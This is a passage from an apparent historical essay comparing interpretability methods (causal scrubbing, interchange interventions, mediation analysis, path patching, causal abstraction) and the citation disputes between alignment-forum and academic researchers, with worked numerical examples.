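The December version keeps all of this with small changes. Neither version discusses the papers by Geiger and colleagues when covering related work, although both describe a hypothesis as a correspondence between the model's graph and one that people can interpret. The Stanford group had defined constructive abstraction in 2021 as nearly the same kind of correspondence.

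### The argument in the comments

A reader of Redwood Research's post noticed the resemblance and linked to the Stanford work in a comment. The reply called causal scrubbing "a pretty different algorithm", though one for a related problem. Erik Jenner, who was developing a similar method, disagreed. Jenner listed four differences between causal scrubbing and the Stanford method, but considered the two different implementations of fundamentally the same idea. Another commenter then noted that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed all but one of those differences.

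In February 2023 Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, published a much broader criticism on the same forums. Casper wrote that interpretability researchers in the alignment community were too isolated, that they advised newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature, and that they had repeatedly renamed or reinvented existing ideas. Casper's most detailed example concerned the way a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Alignment researchers called this "polysemanticity" and "superposition", while other machine learning researchers had studied closely related problems as "entanglement" since at least 2012.

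Casper called causal scrubbing exciting and did not count it as a case of reinvention. Casper thought it might become a practical way to test hypotheses, but had reservations about finding hypotheses by scrubbing away whatever a network could do without, which Casper saw as a form of network compression. Researchers had shown in 2020 that pruning a network with random weights can leave a part that performs a task, so finding such a part doesn't show that the full network works the way the part does.

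A commenter, Tan Zhi-Xuan, brought up the Stanford work. Tan, also a doctoral student at MIT, studied how to infer people's goals and saw the same isolation in alignment research on that subject. Tan suggested that causal scrubbing might be another rediscovery, of work by Geiger, Icard and Potts, but admitted to not having looked closely. The comment quoted a passage about the group's papers from the Stanford AI Lab's blog. According to that post, Li, Nye and Andreas had already used the Stanford group's method in 2021 to look for representations of meaning in language models, so it was known outside the group that invented it.

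One of the causal scrubbing researchers replied that they had been "quite familiar" with the Stanford work before writing their post and thought it "importantly different". The researcher added that they had forgotten to cite it ("whoops") and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper. Tan was glad to hear it.

Another reader defended reinvention and strongly downvoted Casper's post, mainly because they thought it useful to approach an old idea from a new angle and that Casper had caricatured the case for doing so. Someone else agreed that alignment researchers could read more widely but found "reinventing" far too strong a word for some of the examples. Casper asked for the best case for working in isolation but found the answer unpersuasive. Casper thought the separate vocabulary for superposition had done harm by dividing researchers working on the same problem.

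### Hypotheses on which the methods disagree

In June 2023 Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev published a detailed comparison on the Alignment Forum. They wrote that several lines of research had "mostly independently" arrived at similar ideas of what makes an explanation of a network correct. Garriga-Alonso had helped to invent causal scrubbing, and the three thanked Geiger and Chan for discussions and feedback, so their account of the history had input from both sides. There is no evidence, however, that Geiger or Chan endorsed the phrase "mostly independently".

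The two methods differ mainly in what they predict. An interchange intervention may change the output, as long as the output changes in the way the proposed algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing allows only swaps that change nothing in the interpretation, then checks whether the network's average performance stays the same.

As a result, causal scrubbing accepts an uninformative hypothesis. Jenner and colleagues describe an interpretation in which every node stores the entire input. The network that adds three numbers actually stores the sum of the first two in S and the third in W, but a researcher could propose that S and W each hold all three numbers and that the last step adds up the three numbers in S. Under causal scrubbing, the researcher may then replace S only with its value on an input that has the same three numbers. This replacement changes nothing, so the hypothesis gets a perfect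 score.

An interchange intervention exposes the mistake. With [1, 3, 5] as the base input and [4, 5, 6] as the source input, the hypothesis predicts that swapping S gives 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, but the network returns 9 + 5 = 14. Redwood knew about the general problem and experimented with penalizing explanations for their size, so that a claim that everything matters would not automatically score best.

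Early interchange interventions fail to catch a different mistake. In another of the comparison's examples, a network has five identical units that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs true if at least three units output true. The wrong hypothesis is that two units check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both, with at least four needing to output true. If we swap one unit at a time, the network's output never changes because the other four units still give the original answer. The hypothesis also predicts no change, so it passes every test.

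Causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis because it replaces the values of all five units at once. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, so the network normally returns true a third of the time. If the reference input is 7, the units that supposedly check only the lower limit can take their values from 7 or 18, and those that supposedly check only the upper limit can take theirs from 1 or 7. Each of these four units therefore outputs true with probability one half. The fifth can take its value only from 7, so it always outputs true. The network then returns true if at least two of the other four units also output true, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. The reference inputs 1 and 18 always give false, so the scrubbed network returns true in 11/48 of all cases, or 23%, instead of 33%.

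The method in the early Stanford papers tested one variable at a time, as in the experiment on quantified sentences, and would have accepted this hypothesis. The group's later method allows several swaps at once and would reject it. Causal scrubbing is still stricter in one respect, because it splits the graph into a tree, as Redwood's 2023 version of path patching does. Two steps that use the same earlier result can then receive it from different inputs. This can reveal errors that no combination of ordinary swaps would, but the number of calculations may grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

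Jenner, giving only personal views, suggested that each method's particular combination of features was largely a historical accident. One could, for instance, run interchange interventions on a tree, or have causal scrubbing compare outputs one example at a time. A commenter who evidently belonged to the causal scrubbing team liked the comparison but objected to two points. They saw the tree as a way to state more precise hypotheses rather than as a stricter test, and they did not consider the ban on swaps that change the interpretation fundamental, though nobody had yet written up a version without it. They also thought the comparison should have said more about how causal scrubbing decides which swaps to make. One of the three authors mostly agreed.

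If both sides are right about this, the methods have more in common than the published algorithms suggest. Jenner, meanwhile, had come to see them as slightly more different. In an update to the earlier comment on Redwood's post, Jenner said the list of differences had overlooked the effect of the tree. In another reply in the same thread, Jenner called the choice of swaps a bigger difference than it had first seemed.

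### Knowing, building on and citing

Besides the reply to Tan, a citation supports the claim that Redwood's researchers already knew the Stanford work. Shlegeris had co-written *Interpretability in the Wild*, the indirect-object paper, and its first version, from November 2022, cites the 2021 paper on causal abstraction. So at least one of the eight had co-written a paper citing that work before the December post appeared. A reader who checked only the references in the causal scrubbing post would have wrongly concluded that the team didn't know of it.

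It is less clear when they learned of the Stanford work. The reply says they were familiar with it before they wrote the post, but they may have thought of the method long before then. The draft thanks Kshitij Sachan for contributing to "early versions" of causal scrubbing, but doesn't give dates for those versions.

There is little sign that the team built on the Stanford work, though they knew of it. The sources they named account for most of the method: the indirect-object work for swapping activations between inputs, and ARC for treating everything as random unless the hypothesis specifies otherwise. If they had started from interchange interventions, they would probably have kept the central part of the Stanford method, the check that an output changes as predicted. Without that check, the empty hypothesis passes. Causal scrubbing is therefore best described as developed with knowledge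 of the Stanford work but not derived from it, though an early version may have been invented independently.

This applies to the idea of testing a whole interpretation by swaps, but not to the swap itself. The indirect-object researchers had described path patching as a generalization of the mediation analysis by Vig and colleagues. Through them, causal scrubbing is at least indirectly linked to the academic work of 2020, though Redwood's post doesn't mention Vig's paper either.

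The author who replied to Tan admitted that the missing citation was a mistake, which is credible because the admission went against the team's interest. The statement that the methods were "importantly different" served the team's interest, but the examples by Jenner and colleagues largely support it.

Those examples also support the defence of reinvention. Redwood worked from different sources and developed a test that made many swaps at once, split shared steps into separate copies and gave one score for an entire explanation. The early Stanford papers did none of these things. A team that started from the Stanford method might have kept testing one variable at a time. When two groups reach similar tests by different routes, there is also some reason to think the idea is sound.

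But while this is a reason to let people develop ideas separately, it doesn't justify leaving out the other work when they publish. The omission mattered less to the Redwood researchers, who already knew the papers, than to their readers. Many of those readers followed interpretability mainly through the forums, and they could not learn from the post that another group had a theory of the same problem and a test that the empty hypothesis fails.

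The paper promised in the reply to Tan may be Redwood's April 2023 paper on path patching, which does discuss the Stanford work.

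## Formal unification and published histories, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, soon after Redwood published causal scrubbing, the Stanford group posted a preprint titled *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*. In it, Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) argued that mediation analysis and several other ways of explaining AI models are special cases of causal abstraction, the relation between a network and a simpler model that they had tested on BERT in 2021. The final version, by Geiger and ten colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025 and also covered path patching and causal scrubbing.

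The preprint cites neither *Interpretability in the Wild* nor the causal scrubbing post, which Redwood had published two months and one month earlier, respectively. The Stanford group fitted the theory to Redwood's methods later, at some point before the last revision in December 2024. The fact that one theory covers all these methods therefore does not by itself show that the groups had discovered the same thing, because the fit is only as informative as the translation of each method into the theory.

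### Two models and a score

The theory compares a network L with a simpler model H. A map τ translates states of the network into states of H, and a second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on H. If H is a perfect abstraction, a researcher gets the same result by intervening on the network and translating its final state as by translating the intervention first and carrying it out in H. For imperfect matches, the researcher computes a score:

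$$\mathbb{S}_{I\sim P}\bigl[\mathrm{Sim}\bigl(\tau(L_I),\; H_{\omega(I)}\bigr)\bigr].$$

L_I is the state of the network after intervention I, and H_ω(I) is the state of the simple model after the matching intervention. The researcher chooses the similarity measure Sim, the probability distribution P over interventions, and the statistic 𝕊, usually an average. If Sim is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, and the interventions are swaps, the average is interchange intervention accuracy. Other choices reproduce, at least approximately, the scores that other groups used.

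### Mediation analysis as a chain of three variables

The translation of mediation analysis is short enough to work through with the network that adds three numbers, storing the sum of the first two in S and the third in W. Let Y(i, j) again be the output when the network reads input i while the mediator has its value from input j. With b as the base input and s as the source input, Geiger and colleagues define

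$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(s,s) - Y(b,b), \quad \mathrm{DE} = Y(s,b) - Y(b,b), \quad \mathrm{IE} = Y(b,s) - Y(b,b).$$

These are the total, direct and indirect effects that Vig and colleagues measured, except that Vig's group divided by the original value.

1. Sort the network's variables into groups. The three input numbers become X, the mediator becomes Z, and the output becomes Y. We first choose S as the mediator.
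2. Remove every other variable by substituting its formula wherever the network uses it. Here that means W, so the output S + W becomes Z plus the third number in X.
3. Draw an arrow for each remaining dependence. Y depends on Z, but also directly on X, because of the third number.
4. Compute the effects for b = [1, 3, 5] and s = [4, 5, 6]. The total effect is 15 − 9 = 6, the indirect effect 14 − 9 = 5, and the direct effect 10 − 9 = 1.

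The indirect effect is smaller than the total effect, so S does not completely mediate the effect of the input. If we instead treat S and W together as a single mediator, Z, then Y depends only on Z, and the graph is a chain, X → Z → Y. Swapping both values gives 9 + 6 = 15, so the indirect effect is 6, which equals the total effect.

This agreement holds in general. Let h(x) be the mediator's value on input x, and f(x, z) the output when the network reads x and the mediator is z. The indirect effect equals the total effect if f(b, h(s)) = f(s, h(s)). For this to hold for every pair of inputs, the output must not depend on whether the network reads b or s once the mediator's value is fixed. The missing arrow from X to Y expresses this condition, at least for values the mediator can actually take.

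The translation is exact, but it captures little of the 2020 experiment's purpose. It makes complete mediation equivalent to a graph, whereas Vig and colleagues mostly wanted to measure the share of the effect that passed through a given head or neuron. Complete mediators are also easy to find. The residual stream at all positions after any layer is one, because the later layers take no other input. In this model, Z represents only the network's own activations, since both maps leave what they map unchanged. By contrast, when the Stanford group looked for *lexrel* in BERT, the corresponding variable had two named values, and the experiment tested whether the vector behaved like them.

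### A swap inside a swap

Path patching requires an extra step. An ordinary interchange intervention sets a component to a value it has on some real input. In path patching, the receiver gets a value that it may never have on any input, because only the sender has changed. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a recursive interchange intervention, in which the inserted value is itself the result of an earlier swap. With H as the sender, R as the receiver and F as the frozen heads, the two steps are

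$$r^{*} = R^{\,H \leftarrow s,\;F \leftarrow b}(b), \qquad \text{patched output} = N^{\,R \leftarrow r^{*}}(b).$$

Suppose the sender outputs 2 on the base input and 5 on the source input. The receiver triples the sender's output and adds the output of another head, which is 1 on the base input and 4 on the source input. The model's score is the sum of the sender's and receiver's outputs, so the base run gives 2 + 7 = 9. In the inner swap, the sender becomes 5 and the other head stays frozen at 1, so the receiver outputs 16, a value that occurs in neither ordinary run. The outer swap inserts 16 into the base run, for a score of 2 + 16 = 18. Copying the receiver's output directly from the source run would insert 19 instead and give 21.

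This accurately restates the 2022 procedure. It also supports Wang and colleagues' remark that path patching generalizes the swap used in mediation analysis, since a recursive swap with one level is an ordinary swap.

Causal scrubbing fits less neatly into the unified framework. Geiger and colleagues group it with ablation methods because the researcher never intervenes on the proposed interpretation, and uses it only to select inputs that agree on a given step. Their simple model of scrubbing therefore has three variables: the input, a switch that records whether anyone has intervened, and the output. It predicts that the behaviour will persist when the switch is on. It omits the steps that the researcher claimed to have found, such as a check on whether the first number exceeds 3.

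The 2025 article also scores scrubbing differently, using the proportion of outputs that stay correct, while Redwood reported how much of the loss the scrubbed network recovered. A different choice of Sim could probably bring the two scores closer. But the steps missing from the translation reflect the disagreement that Jenner and colleagues described in 2023, over whether a test should include swaps that change the interpretation's answer.

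### What else the theory covers

The theory also takes in methods that nobody would count as rediscoveries of activation patching. LIME, which dates from 2016, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to a network's behaviour on similar inputs. It never examines the network's activations. Its measure of fit is

$$\mathrm{LIME}(H, L, \Delta_x) = \frac{1}{|\Delta_x|}\sum_{x'\in\Delta_x} \mathrm{Distance}\bigl(L(x'),\,H(x')\bigr),$$

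where Δ_x is a set of inputs close to x. To bring this under causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues treat feeding an input to a network as an intervention. The simple model then needs only two variables, input and output. They acknowledge that LIME's inventors did not conceive it as a causal method, and that it gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour. It could not distinguish our adder from one that adds the last two numbers first.

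The article represents concept erasure, the family of methods that includes amnesic probing, with the same kind of on/off variable as causal scrubbing. Its framework also covers probes, principal component analysis (a standard way of summarizing data) and steering a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations.

| Method | Simple model in the theory | What the researcher does to the network | Uses activations from a second input |
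|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Input → output | Feeds it similar inputs | No |
| Concept erasure | Input and switch → output | Deletes a concept from its activations | No |
| Causal scrubbing | Input and switch → output | Replaces the values on every connection | Yes |
| Mediation analysis (Vig and colleagues) | Input → mediator → output | Swaps the mediator | Yes |
| Interchange interventions | Any algorithm the researcher proposes | Swaps the activations assigned to a variable | Yes |

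A theory this broad would have covered the methods of 2020 to 2022 whether or not they had converged, so its coverage is weak evidence that they did. The last column is better evidence because it shows that mediation analysis, interchange interventions, path patching and causal scrubbing share an operation that LIME and concept erasure lack. But readers could see this from the original papers without a general theory.

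The article doesn't always categorize methods by that operation. Its overview lists the gender bias paper and the first Stanford paper under interchange interventions. It lists the work of Besserve and colleagues under steering, although in 2018 they copied activations between two generated images, which meets the article's definition of an interchange intervention and is the earliest known example of one. Causal tracing appears under both mediation analysis and ablation, where it is described as "adding random noise to the activations". That description covers the corruption but omits the restored activation, which is the swap.

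### Maps that do the network's work

Another objection concerns the maps between network and algorithm. Researchers need these maps because a network may spread one of the algorithm's variables over several units. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that returns 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. It stores the bits in two hidden units, but on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each unit contains a mixture of both bits.

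With [0, 1] as the base input and [1, 1] as the source input, swapping the first bit should change the answer to 1. If we copy the first unit's value, the network's final sum is about 2.2 instead of the required 2, and it returns 0. If we rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, swap the first bit and rotate them forward again, the sum is 2 and the network returns 1. A rotation is a linear map, and most researchers use only linear maps.

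The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complex the maps between a network and an algorithm can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if these maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, researchers can map any neural network to any algorithm. Finding such a match would then reveal nothing about the network.

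A small example shows how a map can create a match. A network copies two bits into hidden units p and q and returns p. Suppose someone claims that the network sets a variable V to 1 if the bits differ, stores q in a variable K, and returns 1 if V and K differ. This algorithm always gives the same answer as the network, even though the network doesn't use q to compute its output.

An ordinary swap with [0, 0] as the base input and [0, 1] as the source input shows that the claim is false. V is 1 on the source input and K is 0 on the base input, so the algorithm predicts 1. But whether we look for V in p, in q or in both, the swap leaves p at 0 and the network returns 0.

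Suppose the researcher now translates p and q into V and K, swaps V, and translates back. The base values become V = 0 and K = 0, the swap changes V to 1, and the translation back gives p = 1 and q = 0. The network returns 1, as the algorithm predicted, and every other swap succeeds too. The map compares the bits, which the network never does. With a linear map, the network's output would be the sum of one part from the source input and one from the base input. No such sum can express whether two bits differ, so no linear map would pass all the swaps.

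Researchers had met this problem with probes, where a sufficiently powerful classifier can compute a property that the network itself never computed. Sutter and colleagues argue that researchers who drop the restriction to linear maps have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better match. They conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks encode information.

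Geiger and colleagues had taken the opposite position two months earlier. They worried that assuming linearity would be too restrictive, and wanted the theory to allow any way of dividing a network into separate features. They argued that the usefulness of a particular division is a hypothesis that experiments can refute. The two-bit network is a difficult case for this view because the misleading map passes every swap test.

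*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which appeared a month after the paper by Sutter and colleagues, reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Clear examples of non-linear storage come from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. If large models store their variables linearly, the restriction to linear maps would miss few of them. However, researchers who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

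The proof weakens claims that a particular network follows a particular algorithm more than it weakens the unification of methods. The translation of mediation analysis remains valid because it uses no complicated map, but it is limited because it gives little information about the mediator.

### Competing histories

The Stanford theory treats mediation analysis as a special case, while Mueller and colleagues organize the whole field around it. In their survey, whose journal version appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, they complain that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundation. They classify past work by the kind of mediator it examines, such as a neuron or an attention head, and by how researchers search for mediators. They argue that this gives the field a more cohesive narrative.

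Their formula for an indirect effect allows any replacement value, so it covers ablation and the swap in an interchange intervention, but not the comparison with an algorithm's prediction. Each group can thus describe much of the other's method in its own terms. The two methods are evidently closely related, but each group has a stake in the one it chose as more fundamental. Among the survey's co-authors, Belinkov helped write the gender bias, grammar and causal tracing papers, and David Bau helped develop causal tracing. Geiger, Potts and Icard had spent five years on causal abstraction by the time their article appeared.

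Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers use "activation patching" inconsistently, sometimes only for swaps and sometimes for ablations too. They propose keeping it as a loose term for any intervention on hidden vectors and reserving "interchange intervention", their own term from 2020, for swaps.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied language models in parallel. One grew out of natural language processing and met at BlackboxNLP. The other came from AI safety, called its field "mechanistic interpretability", and until mid-2023 shared most of its work on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by the lead authors' background and contacts, because methods no longer distinguish the two communities.

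In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the first application of activation patching to neural networks to Vig and colleagues and to Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020. This is correct for the language papers covered here, but Besserve and colleagues had swapped activations in image generators two years earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe also have a stake in this history, since they cite their own earlier papers on training dynamics and attention among the academic work that preceded similar research in the safety community. But they thank Belinkov and Elazar as well as Neel Nanda and Chris Olah for discussions, so they consulted people in both communities.

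Saphra and Wiegreffe contrast their attribution with Nanda's. In a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda credited activation patching to the causal tracing paper by Meng and colleagues. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda counted patching as mechanistic interpretability but not ROME, the editing method from the same paper, and explained that the field differed from others in its "culture" and "research taste".

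The attribution gets the priority wrong, since Meng and colleagues themselves credited Vig's group with introducing causal mediation to find neurons. But it is useful evidence of how the technique spread. Nanda had helped write both of Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits, neither of which used swaps between inputs. If other alignment researchers also knew the technique mainly from causal tracing, it reached them from the mediation group through a paper Belinkov co-wrote. Newcomers who relied on such guides were unlikely to trace it further back, because popular introductions often began their account of language models in 2021 or 2022.

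Geiger and colleagues responded to *Mechanistic?* in a footnote. They accept that the name "mechanistic interpretability" often signals membership of a culture, but prefer a narrow technical meaning, the causal analysis of a model's internal mechanisms. Their examples of such analysis are the gender bias paper, their own papers from 2020 and 2021, and causal tracing, so under their definition academics founded the field. The footnote cites *Interpretability in the Wild* only as an example of the culture, although that paper uses many causal interventions.

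### Complaints of reinvention

Casper's February 2023 criticism came from someone who posted on the alignment forums. Academic language researchers made similar complaints on social media later that year and in 2024, and Saphra and Wiegreffe collected several. Belinkov wrote that a paper on reading and controlling models' representations did not engage with "a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others objected that a result was not new, or that people studying large language models ignored Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences.

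The complaints document a real lack of contact, but they are poor evidence about activation patching, because those with a clear subject concern other topics, such as probing, the geometry of representations or what a model can infer from the contexts in which a word appears. Saphra and Wiegreffe also take most of their examples of repeated work from other topics, including sparse encoding and the analysis of single neurons. They credit Anthropic's work on induction heads with going beyond earlier studies of attention, because it explained how pairs of heads work together.

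Alignment researchers had several explanations for the separation. Olah has said that the word "mechanistic" was meant to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept this and consider the approach new in computer vision. The overlap arose in 2021, when the same researchers turned to language models, which another community was already studying with similar aims. Some alignment researchers also opposed publishing any interpretability results because they feared speeding up dangerous AI, while others wanted more contact with academics.

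Publication habits also kept the groups apart. Nanda acknowledged in a 2023 panel discussion that the safety community's growing interest in academic conferences had not extended to the specialist venues for language research. One deterrent was ACL's restriction on preprints, which it has since dropped. Many academic language researchers, in turn, did not know that a second community was growing on the forums, and alignment researchers may have taken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

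### Signs of merging

The panel took place at BlackboxNLP, whose organizers had invited researchers from the safety community to discuss the divide. Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, also publicly asked safety researchers to submit papers to language conferences. In 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Its organizers included Geiger, Nanda and Lawrence Chan, the first author of the causal scrubbing post. That post, published less than two years earlier, had omitted Geiger's work. David Bau and the physicist Max Tegmark were among the organizers of another series of meetings in New England.

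Joint authorship is stronger evidence of convergence than joint appearances, since co-authors have to agree on a text. Belinkov, Bau and Samuel Marks were all co-authors of the survey by Mueller and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign Marks's earlier work with Tegmark to the safety community. The groups have also begun to use common tests. Geiger and colleagues point to a 2024 benchmark that uses interchange interventions to compare methods for finding features in a model, so researchers can score methods from either community on the same task.

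The January 2023 preprint presented the Stanford theory as a foundation for "explainable artificial intelligence", but the published title calls it *A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The work was supported by Open Philanthropy, which Saphra and Wiegreffe name as one of the major charitable funders of mechanistic interpretability. They describe many academic researchers adopting the label in these years, partly because students and funders were looking for it. The new title fits that pattern, though the Stanford group may simply have considered it a better description.

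These are individual cases, and Saphra and Wiegreffe also rely on selected papers and posts. Their paper comes closest to a measurement with Saphra's count from one machine learning conference in 2020, where more than three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. This helps explain why researchers from computer vision knew little of the language literature, but it does not measure contact between the groups that developed activation patching.

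Reference lists are rough evidence that by early 2023 the Stanford group was reading Anthropic more closely than Anthropic had been reading academic research on causal methods a year before. Anthropic's paper on induction heads cites nothing on mediation analysis or interchange interventions. The preprint by Geiger and colleagues, which appeared ten months later, discusses that paper and four others from the circuits programme.
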